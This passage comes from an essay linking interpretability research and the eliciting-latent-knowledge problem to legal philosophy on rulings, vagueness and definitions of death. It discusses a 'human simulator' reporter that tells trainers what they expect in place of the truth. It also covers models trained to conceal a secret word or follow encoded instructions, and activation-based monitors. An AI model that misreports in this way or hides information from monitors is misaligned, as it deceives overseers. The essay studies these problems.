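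Developers don't have a list of the features that people think in. Lang and Forré prove that developers don't need one if a linear map takes the features they do have to the human ones and also fits the beliefs people form from their observations. To work out what people value, developers also need feedback on a wide enough range of observations. Requiring the map to be linear rules out many trivial interpretations, but not all of them. A weighted sum of 1,000 features can match any scores on 1,000 cases, unless some cases' features are weighted sums of other cases' features. The requirement therefore does little to exclude such interpretations until the labelled cases outnumber the features, and a large model has a great many features.

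Preserving structure isn't a complete defence either, because different things can have the same structure. Without its labels, a model of planets circling the sun could pass for an old-fashioned model of an atom. People know which is which partly because of the history of the words. "Neptune" refers to Neptune because astronomers gave the planet that name in the 1840s and others learned it from them. The critic who raised the problem of interpretations that are too easy to construct suggests that developers use history in a similar way, by watching a predictor during training, noting when it first forms a detector for cats or diamonds, and tracking that detector as the network grows.

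The critic would also train the reporter on the work of experts who study the insides of neural networks, to interpret a network's parts as they do. The reporter would copy any systematic mistakes the experts made. But its training would then include evidence about the predictor's structure, whereas the trainers' labels are evidence only about what the trainers believe.

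## Whether present models share human concepts, at the centre and at the edges

Developers can track a network's cat detector as the network grows only if the network forms one. Researchers have looked for human concepts inside image models, language models and chess programs, and have found many. Nearly all of this evidence concerns ordinary photographs, sentences and chess positions, the equivalent of Hart's plain cases. Two people can agree that every motor car is a vehicle and still disagree about whether a toy car is one, so agreement between models and humans on ordinary cases is weak evidence that they agree on strange ones.

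### Photographs and their captions

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that capable neural networks are converging on one statistical model of reality. On this view, photographs and sentences both carry information about the same world, so networks that learn from either should come to represent it in much the same way.

A network turns each input into a vector, a long list of numbers, and inputs that it treats as similar get vectors that lie close together. Huh and colleagues took 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia, gave the pictures to image models and the captions to language models, and checked whether both kinds of model put the same items close together. For each item *i*, let *I*(*i*) be the *k* items whose pictures lie nearest to its picture, and *C*(*i*) the *k* items whose captions lie nearest to its caption. With *n* items,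 the score is

(1/*n*) Σ |*I*(*i*) ∩ *C*(*i*)| / *k*

Two models score 1 if they pick the same neighbours for every item. With *k* set to 10, chance would give about 0.01. Better language models scored higher, but the highest score was only 0.16, which means the two models shared fewer than two neighbours in ten on average. Huh and colleagues left open whether this was strong agreement obscured by noise or poor agreement.

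They expected the trend to continue because few representations suit many tasks at once, which should push general-purpose networks towards the same one. Such convergence would help anyone who wants a direct translator, since the function *T* between two similar representations ought to be simple. It would also suggest that conditions like those of the natural latents theorem often hold in practice.

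Later tests have narrowed the claim a good deal. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identified two ways in which bigger networks can look more alike than they are. On some measures, longer vectors produce a positive score even when two networks have nothing in common. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, and deeper networks offer more chances of a lucky one. To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to their pictures, and recalculated the best match many times. If *s* is the original score and *τ* is roughly the score that only 5% of the shuffled comparisons exceed, the corrected score is

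max(0, (*s* − *τ*) / (1 − *τ*))

They applied this to 204 pairs of models. The correlation between one standard measure of overall similarity and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for the neighbour score stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks increasingly agree about which things are near each other, but not about the distances between them.

Even this may overstate the agreement, since a small collection may offer so few close matches that two models pick the same one despite their differences. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, enlarged the collection from 1,024 items to 15 million, and the score for one pair of models fell from 0.135 to 0.008, or about one shared neighbour for every twelve items. In the larger collection, an image model might match a photograph of a car with another car in the same pose, while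 a language model matched its caption with one about the same make of car, both reasonable choices. Pairs of models that used the same kind of data still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the large collections, so the size of the collection can't explain the drop by itself.

Agreement about broad categories remained. The score stayed stable when Koepke and colleagues let *k* grow with the collection so that it always covered 1% of the items. Image and language models reached 83–92% of the agreement found between image models on a measure that mostly reflects the broadest differences between items, but only 51–58% on one that grades the whole ordering of similarities. Longer captions helped, but the gain levelled off at between 100 and 250 words. Stronger language models did not close the gap either.

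The courts' method depends on fine-grained judgments of similarity. A judge deciding whether a park's vehicle ban covers an electric toy car already knows that it belongs with other wheeled things, and has to decide whether it is closer to a motorcycle or a pram. An AI could share all of our broad categories and still choose a different precedent.

You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, give a somewhat more hopeful account. They linked all the items in each model with the shortest set of connections that joins every one of them, and then counted the connections that two models had in common. This agreement, which concerns the layout of the whole collection, also rose as the models became more capable. It weakened when You and colleagues required the lengths of the connections to match. They gave each shared connection a weight of

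*w* = exp(−|ln *d*₁ − ln *d*₂| / *τ*)

where *d*₁ and *d*₂ are its lengths in the two models, after rescaling, and *τ* now controls how strict the comparison is. With *τ* = 1, a connection twice as long in one model as in the other still counts for half. With *τ* = 0.0001, even a 1% difference reduces the weight to practically nothing, which is far stricter than any translator would need. A judge who wants only the closest precedent can do without distances. But Hart's judge also has to ask whether the resemblance is close enough, and for that an ordering may not suffice.

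Models can also represent a case similarly but give different answers. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), which covers language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, locates most of the similarity in the layers that process the input, before those that determine the answer. The similarity was greatest on hard problems, where the models' reasoning failed. Untrained networks with random parameters resembled one another even more than trained ones did, so much of the similarity probably comes from their shared design.

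The most direct test of translation is to match two models' representations without any labelled pairs. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for Cross-Modal Alignment*, tried this on five datasets. The matching worked on COCO, a set of captioned everyday photographs, but failed on the other four, which covered environmental sounds, chest X-rays and 3D CT scans. Medical images were the hardest to match, because little of their variation corresponds to anything in the text.

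Sun and colleagues' method did well when given about a twentieth as many pairs of X-rays and text as other models had used. A few answers from people can therefore help a lot, at least where people know the answers, as radiologists do with X-rays.

### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Chess offers cleaner evidence than captions, because DeepMind's AlphaZero became a very strong player without human examples. It started from the rules and improved by playing against itself, so it can't have copied human concepts from people. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* nevertheless reports that researchers could calculate many human chess concepts accurately from the state of its network.

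However, a program may contain human concepts without relying on them much. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) examined a different network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but with only 50–65% accuracy in the deeper layers, which contribute more to its strength. A reporter that read the early layers would find many familiar concepts but might miss the reasons for the move.

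In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for chess concepts that AlphaZero had learned and people did not already know. Their study is the closest anyone has come to teaching people a superhuman concept. They had some reason to expect such concepts, because in one late layer of the network AlphaZero's own games spanned 8,269 independent dimensions and grandmasters' games spanned 7,857.

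AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring many possible continuations. Schut and colleagues compared the continuation it chose with inferior ones it had considered. Let *z*ₜ⁺ be the state of a layer after *t* moves of the chosen line, and *z*ₜ⁻ its state at the same point of an inferior line. They searched for a vector *v*, with as few non-zero entries as possible, such that

*v* · *z*ₜ⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*ₜ⁻ for every *t*

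Such a vector represents something that the chosen line of play has more of throughout than the alternatives. This might be a well-known idea or an accident of one position, so the researchers filtered the candidates. They kept a concept only if an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero could learn it from example positions and then apply it to new ones. This test removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then dropped 27.1% of the remainder because human games could account for those concepts as well as AlphaZero's own games could. Fewer than 2% of the original candidates survived.

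Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part. Each worked through 36 to 48 puzzles covering three or four concepts. They first tried to find the best move in a set of positions, then studied AlphaZero's continuations for those positions, and finally tried new positions that illustrated the same concepts. They received no names or explanations for the concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

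| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The four players' combined score rose from 25% on the first set of puzzles to 47% on the second. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues call the result a proof of concept, which seems right for four players and about a hundred answers. The second set of puzzles may have been easier for some players, and there was no comparison group that studied other positions. The players may also just have learned to look for odd moves, although people at that level already do that.

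In one of the puzzles, a grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a sensible square. AlphaZero moved it to g5 first, provoked Black into attacking it with a pawn, and only then withdrew it to e3. The pawn's advance weakened the defences of Black's king, so White could later give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still have the better position. If the pawn had not moved, the same sacrifice would have lost. Players have long known about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, but the combination surprised the grandmasters, one of whom called part of a related plan "not natural".

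Like the boy who copied his father in church, the grandmasters had examples but no rule, and they managed without one because they already knew what the game was about. Schut and colleagues could describe the concepts only roughly, and they point out that any verbal description will sound like ideas people already have. A new concept may need a new word, as "gestational mother" did. The study therefore suggests that people can sometimes extend their concepts towards a machine's. A reporter has to do the reverse and put what the machine has found into words people already use.

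### Turning internal activity into text

Some newer tools attempt exactly that. An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about the internal activity, or activations, of another language model. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made each oracle by giving extra training to a copy of the model it was to read. They run the original model on some text, copy its activations, and add them to the oracle's own activity at a blank space in a question such as "Is this statement true?" If *h* is the oracle's activity at that space and *v* is the copied vector, the result is

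*h*′ = *h* + |*h*| · *v* / |*v*|

The scaling gives the copied vector the same length as *h*, whatever layer it came from. The oracle learns from about a million examples. In some, it answers questions about a text or about the original model's instructions, and in others, it predicts the words that came before or after the activations.

Karvonen and colleagues then tested the oracles on models that concealed information. In one test, a model had learned to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that examined the model's internals. In another, a model followed encoded instructions, and the oracle identified them 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier method of this kind. They used four models that newer ones have long since overtaken: Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen3 8B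 and Claude Haiku 3.5.

An activation oracle is probably the closest existing thing to the reporter that Christiano and colleagues imagined, and it has a similar weakness. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle can often match an ideal one by reconstructing the original text from the activations and answering from the text alone. Such an oracle would resemble a human simulator that uses the text instead of the footage. The secret word is a better test than most because it appears nowhere in the text, but the oracle failed that test four times out of five.

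Anthropic already builds monitors for its models on tools of this general kind. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey describes translating internal activity into text as tractable, while a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. He adds that the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

An oracle's task is also easier than that of a reporter for the SmartVault, whose predictor might not use language at all. The oracle begins as a copy of the model whose activations it reads, so the two start with the same ontology, and both learned to use words from the same human writing. Success would show that a model can describe states much like its own.

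### When a model picks one meaning

For the purposes of the tests, the secret word and the best chess move are hidden facts, so the tests can't provide evidence about indeterminate questions. Courts have begun to provide some by asking chatbots what words mean.

In an insurance dispute, the American judge Kevin Newsom had to consider whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping", and he consulted ChatGPT about the word's ordinary meaning. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) reports that ChatGPT answered that it could, with a tidy explanation, but that other prompts produced the opposite answer. "Landscaping" can mean making land look better, maintaining its plants or altering the ground, and the dispute depended on which of these the policy covered.

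Gur-Arieh and colleagues use "ambiguity collapse" to describe what happens when a language model interprets a term that has several legitimate meanings and adopts just one, bypassing the ways people normally argue over meaning. They include vague terms as well as ambiguous ones. "Harmful" is ambiguous because it can refer to physical or emotional harm. It is also vague, because even if it is taken to mean emotional harm, nothing fixes how much distress is enough. They exclude words such as "bank", whose correct meaning is usually clear from context.

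A court also picks one meaning, but it normally gives reasons that the losing side can attack on appeal. The chatbot's answer looks like a fact about English, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues call the value judgement hidden in it "normative smuggling". In one of their examples, a school district in Iowa used ChatGPT in 2023 to find library books that depicted "sex acts", to comply with a state law. The Bible is a borderline case under such a law, but a "yes" or "no" answer would not show that.

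Their conceptual article defines the pattern, classifies the harms it might cause and illustrates them with other people's findings, so it doesn't establish how often models collapse ambiguity or whether newer ones do it less. The chatbots in the trampoline and library examples are out of date. Gur-Arieh and colleagues note that ChatGPT and Claude increasingly offer alternatives when asked to rewrite a sentence, but they argue that training still favours a single confident answer.

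Collapse can be erratic, as with the trampoline, or very regular. In another study that Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe, researchers asked models to make their answers "unbiased". The models responded by ignoring differences between groups, although some reasonable views of fairness require taking those differences into account. They did this consistently, so no test of consistency would have detected the collapse.

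Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore disagree with He and colleagues, who treated disagreement among models about constitutional rules as a defect to reduce. In He and colleagues' experiment, the models disagreed about what served "humanity's benefit" in 85% of cases. Gur-Arieh and colleagues think we should expect models to disagree when reasonable people also disagree, and that unanimity might be worse because it would make one reading look uniquely correct.

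Each side is right about a different kind of question. If five models disagree about whether a thief has taken the diamond, at least one is wrong, and developers should want the disagreement to disappear. But a split may be the most accurate result when the question is whether the rebuilt stone is the same diamond.

One proposal uses such splits to decide which posts a content moderation system should send to human policymakers. The system rewrites its policy in several equivalent ways, has a model judge the same post under each version, and sends the post on if the verdicts differ. A reporter could use the same test to decide when to answer "ambiguous". The test would miss any case in which the model made the same arbitrary choice every time, as with "unbiased". It would also conflict with training that makes models apply rules uniformly, since it would flag nothing if the model always gave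 the same verdict.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues also suggest, more speculatively, that models could reason by analogy, as Sunstein recommended for lawyers, by comparing a new post with ones that moderators had allowed or removed. For this to work, the model's fine-grained judgments of similarity would need to roughly match the moderators'. Koepke and colleagues found little agreement at that level between image and language models. Language models might well do better with sentences, because they learned to judge similarity from human writing.

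### Human text and human rules

That advantage is also the main reason for caution about superhuman systems. Language models learned from human writing, and image models learned mostly from photographs that people chose to take. If such models share our concepts, the cause might be the world itself or the people who wrote about and photographed it, and comparing the models with one another can't show which. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that developers often set out to build systems that think like people, which could produce convergence even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects to inferring a single underlying reality from convergence between models.

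AlphaZero didn't learn from human text, but it plays a game that people invented. The board, the pieces, the legal moves and the aim of checkmate are the same for the program and the grandmaster. Schut and colleagues could therefore show a player any position, and the player would see at once what was on every square. If a model's ontology and ours don't map neatly onto each other, there might be no equivalent of the board. The grandmasters could also study AlphaZero's continuations and test them against replies of their own, whereas the owner of the SmartVault can't replay the theft.

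Systems like the vault's predictor have received less attention than models of pictures and text. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) describes convergence in such systems as largely unexplored.

*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* speculates that an advanced AI would keep everyday categories such as dogs and tables, because there may be no better way to predict what people will call a dog than to use the features people use. It expects theoretical concepts to change much more, just as physicists have replaced the ancient Greeks' basic account of matter while people still recognise dogs. The chess results loosely fit this speculation. But strange cases often involve both kinds of concept. For example, a mirrored dog will starve for chemical reasons its owner may never have learned, although she asks about it in everyday words.

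## Whether a ruling settles the question or only reports an answer

Some of a court's statements become true because the court makes them, but nothing an AI tells the owner of a mirrored dog will change whether the dog starves.

In the spring of 1886, importers named Nix brought tomatoes into New York from the West Indies. Edward Hedden, the port's customs collector, charged them 10%, the rate for vegetables under the Tariff Act of 1883. Fruit was duty-free, so the importers sued to get their money back. Their lawyer read out dictionary definitions and called two traders with thirty years in the business, who testified that "fruit" and "vegetables" had no special meaning in the trade. In the Supreme Court's opinion in *Nix v. Hedden* (1893, reproduced on FindLaw), Justice Gray conceded that botanists count the tomato as a fruit, but held that the people who buy and sell food call it a vegetable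 because they eat it with the main part of dinner and not as dessert.

Gray wrote as though he were reporting a fact about English. He relied on the judges' own knowledge of the language and treated the dictionaries as aids to memory. OpenJurist's copy of the 1889 ruling shows that the trial judge had also assumed, without evidence to the contrary, that the whole country used the words as people in his district did. If a survey had later shown that most Americans called tomatoes fruit, Gray would have been wrong about how people talk, but the importers would still have lost their money. His ruling fixed how customs officers had to treat tomatoes, but only for the tariff, so it did not conflict with how botanists classify them.

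An AI's report that the diamond is in the vault doesn't make it true. If a thief has the diamond, the report is false. People could attach consequences to the report, for example through an insurance policy that pays out only when the AI reports a theft. A false report would then settle whether the insurer had to pay, but it wouldn't change where the diamond is.

### The scorer who gets it wrong

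Hart uses a game to explain how a ruling can be final and still be mistaken. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, he imagines players who keep their own score by applying the scoring rule and mostly agree. They then appoint a scorer whose decisions nobody may challenge. If the scorer records a run for a batsman who never moved, the run counts even though the decision was mistaken.

Hart thought that equating the score with whatever the scorer says confuses two rules. One makes the scorer's decisions final, and the other is the ordinary scoring rule, which the scorer still has a duty to apply. The batsman's run therefore counts, even though the scorer was wrong to award it. Hart contrasts this with a game he calls "scorer's discretion", in which the scorer can't make a mistake because the only scoring rule is that the scorer decides. The players are still playing cricket if the scorer makes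 an occasional bad decision, but not if the scorer ignores the scoring rule most of the time and they go along with it.

A scorer can be plainly wrong only where the rule has a settled meaning. Where it doesn't, the scorer has to choose, as a judge does with the toy car, and the choice may be unreasonable without being an error about the rule. Hart never gave up this view. *Hart on Judicial Discretion* quotes the postscript to the 1994 edition of his book, where he still wrote that judges fill gaps in the law by using a "limited law-creating discretion".

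Hart also argued that players who state the score after a scorer is appointed are still applying the scoring rule, not predicting what the scorer will say, although their answers no longer count. The difference between applying the rule and predicting the scorer is very close to the difference between the two reporters in the SmartVault, where the people who label the training videos act as final scorers. The direct translator applies the rule. The human simulator predicts the scorer, which would be perfect play in a game of scorer's discretion. The trainers think they are teaching the reporter to apply the rule, but their loss function rewards it for matching the labelers' answers.

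Hart thought one could usually tell whether a person really accepts a rule, because someone who does will cite it when challenged and criticise others for breaking it. The equivalent for a reporter would be a willingness to dispute a trainer's label and point to evidence, which ordinary training discourages. Hart admitted that people can fake their reasons after the event, and a reporter that imitates humans well could presumably do the same.

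### Dworkin's right answers

Dworkin denied that judges have the discretion Hart described. He held that even hard cases nearly always have a right answer, which the judge has a duty to find. To show what finding it would involve, he imagined Hercules, a judge with superhuman learning and patience who can consider every statute and precedent at once when he tests for fit and justification.

One of Dworkin's favourite cases was *Riggs v. Palmer* (1889). Elmer Palmer had poisoned his grandfather to inherit under his will, and New York's law on wills made no exception for murderers. The state's highest court refused to let him inherit. If the law was unsettled, as Hart's account might suggest, the judges made a new rule and applied it to Palmer after the event. Dworkin argued that they had instead found a principle already in the law, that people should not profit from their own wrongs.

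His view explains why lawyers argue about hard cases as if one side were right, and why a ruling doesn't change the law retroactively for the loser. But people can argue sincerely about a question that has no answer, and the unfairness of retroactive rulings doesn't prove that judges never make them.

Endicott thinks vagueness defeats Dworkin's view. He argues that interpreting the law more deeply can't supply a right answer in every case, because no sharp line separates the clear cases from the doubtful ones. He prefers to say that a vague word applies to whatever is sufficiently similar to a standard example, and that deciding what is sufficient takes a judgement of value. He also considers the idea that a community collectively chooses a word's boundaries through how its members use it. Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem limits how individual rankings can be combined into a collective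 one, and Endicott applies it to this idea to conclude that such boundaries could have no precise location.

If Dworkin were right about human concepts generally, the question of whether the rebuilt diamond is the same diamond would have a hidden answer, which would depend on the best interpretation of everything people have said and done about diamonds. A translator would then usually be wrong to answer "ambiguous." A superhuman AI might be the closest anyone comes to building Hercules, Dworkin's ideal judge, but it would need a theory of its community's morality to find the right answer. People couldn't check that answer, since they would be arguing about the same question themselves, so developers would have to rely most on the reporter in the cases that were hardest to test.

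Someone could accept everything Dworkin wrote about courts, though, and still think the owner's question has no answer yet. Dworkin allowed that ties were possible but expected them to be rare because a modern legal system contains so many statutes and decisions. No comparable record exists about diamonds that machines take apart and rebuild.

### Death after the ventilator

Until the middle of the twentieth century, doctors rarely needed to know whether "death" meant the end of the heartbeat or the end of the brain's activity, because when one stopped, the other followed within minutes. With a ventilator, a patient's heart could keep beating for days after the brain had stopped working. In 1959 the French doctors Pierre Mollaret and Maurice Goulon described patients in this condition and called it *coma dépassé*, a state beyond coma.

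In August 1968 a Harvard Medical School committee chaired by the anaesthetist Henry Beecher published *A Definition of Irreversible Coma*, which listed tests for a permanently non-functioning brain. The patient had to show no response even to pain, no reflexes, and no movement or breathing, including during three minutes off the ventilator. A flat recording of the brain's electrical activity could help confirm the result. Doctors had to repeat the tests after at least 24 hours and rule out hypothermia and sedative drugs, which can mimic the condition.

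The claim that patients who met these criteria would never recover was medical, and a single recovery could have refuted it. The statement that they were already dead was a proposal, for which the committee gave two practical reasons. Keeping such patients on ventilators burdened families, hospitals and other patients who needed the beds, and the old criteria caused controversy over obtaining organs for transplants. Surgeons had performed the first human heart transplant only eight months earlier. Both reasons concern what people want a declaration of death to allow them to do, not the patient's condition.

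In 1970 Kansas passed the first American statute to recognise loss of brain function as a criterion of death, and other states followed with different wordings. In 1981 a presidential commission and the main legal and medical associations backed a single text, the Uniform Determination of Death Act. Under this act, a person is dead if circulation and breathing have irreversibly ceased, or if all functions of the entire brain have, including those of the brain stem. Legislatures thus defined the conditions that count as death and left doctors to test for them by accepted medical standards. The commission had also considered counting people as dead once they had permanently lost consciousness, even if they still breathed unaided, but it rejected the idea. No brain scan could have shown whether that decision was right.

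Findings and decisions did affect each other. The commission had argued that the brain holds the body together as a single organism, so that without it only a collection of organs remains. In 1998 the neurologist Alan Shewmon published a survey of about 175 patients who had met the brain criterion but whose bodies survived for at least a week, in a few cases for years. The President's Council on Bioethics accepted in 2008 that this was a serious problem for the old argument. Most of its members kept the criterion anyway, arguing instead that a body with no capacity for consciousness and no drive to breathe has stopped doing the basic work of a living thing.

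In December 2013, doctors in California declared a thirteen-year-old girl, Jahi McMath, dead by the brain criterion. Her family moved her to New Jersey, whose law doesn't allow doctors to use that criterion against a patient's religious beliefs. The move changed her legal status without changing the condition of her brain. She was legally alive there until her heart stopped in June 2018, and the two states issued death certificates more than four years apart. Shewmon later argued from videos that she had regained some responsiveness, but that was a medical dispute that better evidence could in principle have resolved.

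The 1981 act requires the loss of "all functions of the entire brain". The standard tests cover consciousness, reflexes and breathing, but some patients who meet them still have a working hypothalamus, a part of the brain that helps to control hormones. Read literally, the act doesn't count these patients as brain dead. The Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model laws for the American states, set up a committee to revise the act. Its members and advisers disagreed about whether to name particular functions, whether families could object to the use of the brain criterion, and whether to replace "irreversible" with "permanent", which can also describe a loss that someone could reverse but nobody will try to. The committee suspended its work in September 2023 without agreement. Weeks later, the American Academy of Neurology and other medical societies published a guideline that permits doctors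 to declare death even if the brain still helps to control hormones. The societies could establish that the hypothalamus was still working, but when they decided that this didn't matter, they arguably made a choice that the lawmakers had failed to make.

An honest AI in a hospital in 1965 could have told a family that their son's brain would never work again and that his heart would stop soon after the ventilator did. If they had asked whether he was dead, it would have had no answer to report, because nobody had yet decided whether a patient in that condition counted as dead. By saying "yes", the AI would have taken a side on whether surgeons could remove his heart, while seeming to give another medical finding.

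### A bird, a house and a zebra

The Harvard committee knew it was proposing something new, but people can also extend a concept without noticing that they have made a choice. Jackman (1999), in *We Live Forwards but Understand Backwards*, describes an isolated island where birds are the only things that fly. The islanders have a word, "ave", and believe that all aves are alive and that only aves can fly.

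An islander called Edwin sees an aeroplane overhead and calls it an ave. When it lands, he concludes that some aves aren't alive. If he had first seen an aeroplane on the ground, he would have said it was not an ave, and when it took off he would have concluded that things other than aves can fly. "Ave" turns out to mean a flying thing in the first case and a bird in the second. Either way, Edwin believes he has used the word in the same sense all along.

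*Do Semantics Properties Involve the Future?* traces the example to a 1982 paper by the philosopher Mark Wilson and gives a version in which Edwin finds a crashed aircraft and takes it for a house. He had thought all houses were made of wood, and now he thinks he was wrong. So the same machine can come to count as a kind of bird or a kind of house, depending on whether he first sees it flying or lying on the ground.

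Jackman also gives a real case. Naturalists introduced the name "Grant's zebra" around 1820 for a zebra from Kenya, and a few years later "Chapman's zebra" for a different-looking one from what is now Zimbabwe. They later discovered that the two interbreed near the Zambezi and shade into each other. Jackman thinks that if they had explored that region first, they would probably have used "Grant's zebra" for the whole species.

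Jackman concludes that what speakers mean depends partly on how they use their words later. *Do Semantics Properties Involve the Future?* rejects this because it would require Edwin to have already held some belief about "ave" that allowed for machines he had never imagined. The paper also suggests that Edwin would more naturally stop calling the aeroplane an ave once it had landed. These doubts about Edwin are reasonable, but the order of events can matter even if Jackman is wrong about meaning. The zebra case assumes only that naturalists would have drawn the boundaries between kinds elsewhere if they had met the intermediate animals first.

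The machine that rebuilds diamonds could have a similar history. Suppose jewellers first use it to repair scratches by replacing a few atoms, and later to repair chips and then whole facets. People would probably get used to calling the repaired stone the same diamond, and would still do so when the machine had rebuilt it completely. If jewellers instead first used the machine to make a second stone from the pattern of the first, people would call its products copies. An owner whose diamond was rebuilt overnight would then hear "it's the same diamond" in one community and "it's a copy" in the other, and both answers would sound like plain English.

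Jackman calls a word's extension settled at a given moment if it would be the same however history continued from there. By this standard, "the same diamond" is not yet settled for the rebuilt stone. If he is right that later use determines present meaning, an AI might try to answer the owner's question now by predicting what people will eventually say. But an AI that answers millions of questions, or chooses which inventions people encounter first, would help bring about the usage it predicted. It would in effect be making a ruling, even though its later reports would all be accurate.

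### Who may decide

A judge who answers an indeterminate question exercises power over other people and must be entitled to do so. Judges hold office because a government appointed them or voters elected them under public rules. They usually have to publish their reasons, and a legislature that dislikes the result can change the law, as Congress could have done by adding tomatoes to the list of duty-free goods. The parties can also present evidence and reasoned arguments for a decision in their favour, which the legal theorist Lon Fuller thought was the distinctive feature of courts.

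A reporter has none of this by default. At best it is accurate, which is a good reason to believe what it reports about the facts but does not entitle it to choose between two meanings when the facts favour neither. A neurologist can establish better than anyone whether a patient's brain stem has stopped working, but has no special right to decide for everyone else whether that means the patient is dead. The owner of the diamond could give the AI some authority by agreeing to accept its rulings about her own stone. She couldn't do the same for "alive" or "dead", because those rulings would bind people who hadn't agreed to them.

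Lucy (2023) argues in *Algorithms and adjudication* that algorithms cannot realise most of the virtues of the way appeal judges decide hard cases. He describes a program said to predict the decisions of the European Court of Human Rights with an average accuracy of 79%, using groups of up to four words from the text of the cases. Even perfect predictions would be like guessing what Hart's scorer was about to say. Lucy thinks that enthusiasts for machine judges are proposing to replace adjudication rather than improve it, which he calls "not a game-changing intervention, but a game-ending one". The technology he describes is now old, and current models can write fluent legal reasons. But however much models improve, people would still have to appoint them to office and make them answerable to a legislature.

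Whether people would accept a machine judge as fair is a separate question, and researchers have tested it. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, asked Americans to read about a man called John Smith, who wanted a refund for a camera, bail, or a lighter sentence for manslaughter. He always lost. The stories varied in whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether John got a hearing, and whether anyone could follow how the decision-maker had weighed the factors. Participants then rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7. The second study used only the bail story. These were the average effects:

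| Change in the story | First study (1,710 people) | Second study (5,086 people) |
|---|---|---|
| An algorithm decides instead of a human | −0.466 | −0.578 |
| John gets a hearing | +0.297 | +0.287 |
| Others can follow the decision | +0.305 | +0.295 |

Participants valued a hearing before an algorithm, and Chen and colleagues found no clear evidence that they valued it less than a hearing before a human. In the second study, a hearing and an understandable decision together raised perceived fairness by 0.582, almost exactly the size of the penalty for using an algorithm. An AI judge that offered both would therefore seem about as fair as a human judge who offered neither. The penalty was not significantly larger for sentencing, which requires moral judgement, than for the camera case.

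Chen and colleagues collected the answers in 2020 and 2021, before most people had used a chatbot. Respondents read short stories about somebody else's case, and the stories described every decision-maker as highly competent. None of John's cases depended on the meaning of an unclear word, so the results are only indirect evidence about indeterminate questions.

Later work suggests that people are more willing to let an AI report than to let it decide. *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines* (Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, 2023) used stories about policing, school admissions and refugee placement. Participants rated decisions fairest when a machine made predictions and humans remained heavily involved, and least fair when the decisions were fully automated. The US National Center for State Courts (NCSC, 2023) discusses similar findings that people inside and outside the legal professions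 tend to see a procedure as fairer when AI handles only the initial information. It suggests that this may be because people are used to search engines, or because they hope AI will stop judges from forming an opinion first and looking for support afterwards.

Chen and colleagues also estimated what caused the penalty. Beliefs about the algorithm's accuracy accounted for 29% of it, beliefs about its thoroughness for 27%, doubts about whether it understood John's perspective for 12%, and doubts about whether he had a voice for only 2%. Based on these estimates, they suggested that a better record of accuracy might eventually close the gap, though the estimates rest on strong assumptions that they could not test. A better record could work for bail, where a court can later check whether defendants fled, but not for the rebuilt diamond, because no later event could show whether "the same stone"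 was the correct answer.

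## Whether mistaken translations could be found and reversed

Later events sometimes prove a court wrong about a hidden fact. A ring that a servant went to prison for stealing might turn up years later behind a drawer. Judges also make mistakes about the law, and other lawyers can spot these without new evidence. Legal systems have several ways of catching both kinds of mistake.

During the trial, each side searches the other's case for weaknesses because its money or liberty is at stake. The losing side can then look for errors to challenge in the judge's written reasons. An appeal court can reverse the decision, a later court can overrule it as a precedent, and the legislature can amend the statute.

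### Why losing parties make good inspectors

*The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction* (Shavell, 1995) explains why appeals may reduce mistakes more cheaply than better trials would. Better trials cost more in every case, including the many that judges would have decided correctly anyway. But people who lose often know whether the judge wronged them, so their appeals direct the court to the cases most likely to contain a mistake. Suppose judges get 100 of every 1,000 cases wrong. Hearing every case twice would take 1,000 extra hearings, but 100 would be enough if only the people who were wronged appealed.

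Schwartz (1995), in *A Comment on "The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction"*, objected that this sorting would break down. If only wronged parties appealed, a rational appeal judge would infer from the appeal alone that the trial judge had made a mistake, so people with hopeless cases would appeal too. Shavell (1996), in *Reply to a Comment on The Appeals Process*, traced the disagreement to his assumption that appeal judges consider only what happened at the trial. If he is right, the appeal court learns from the losing party's complaint which case to examine, but must find the mistake in the record itself.

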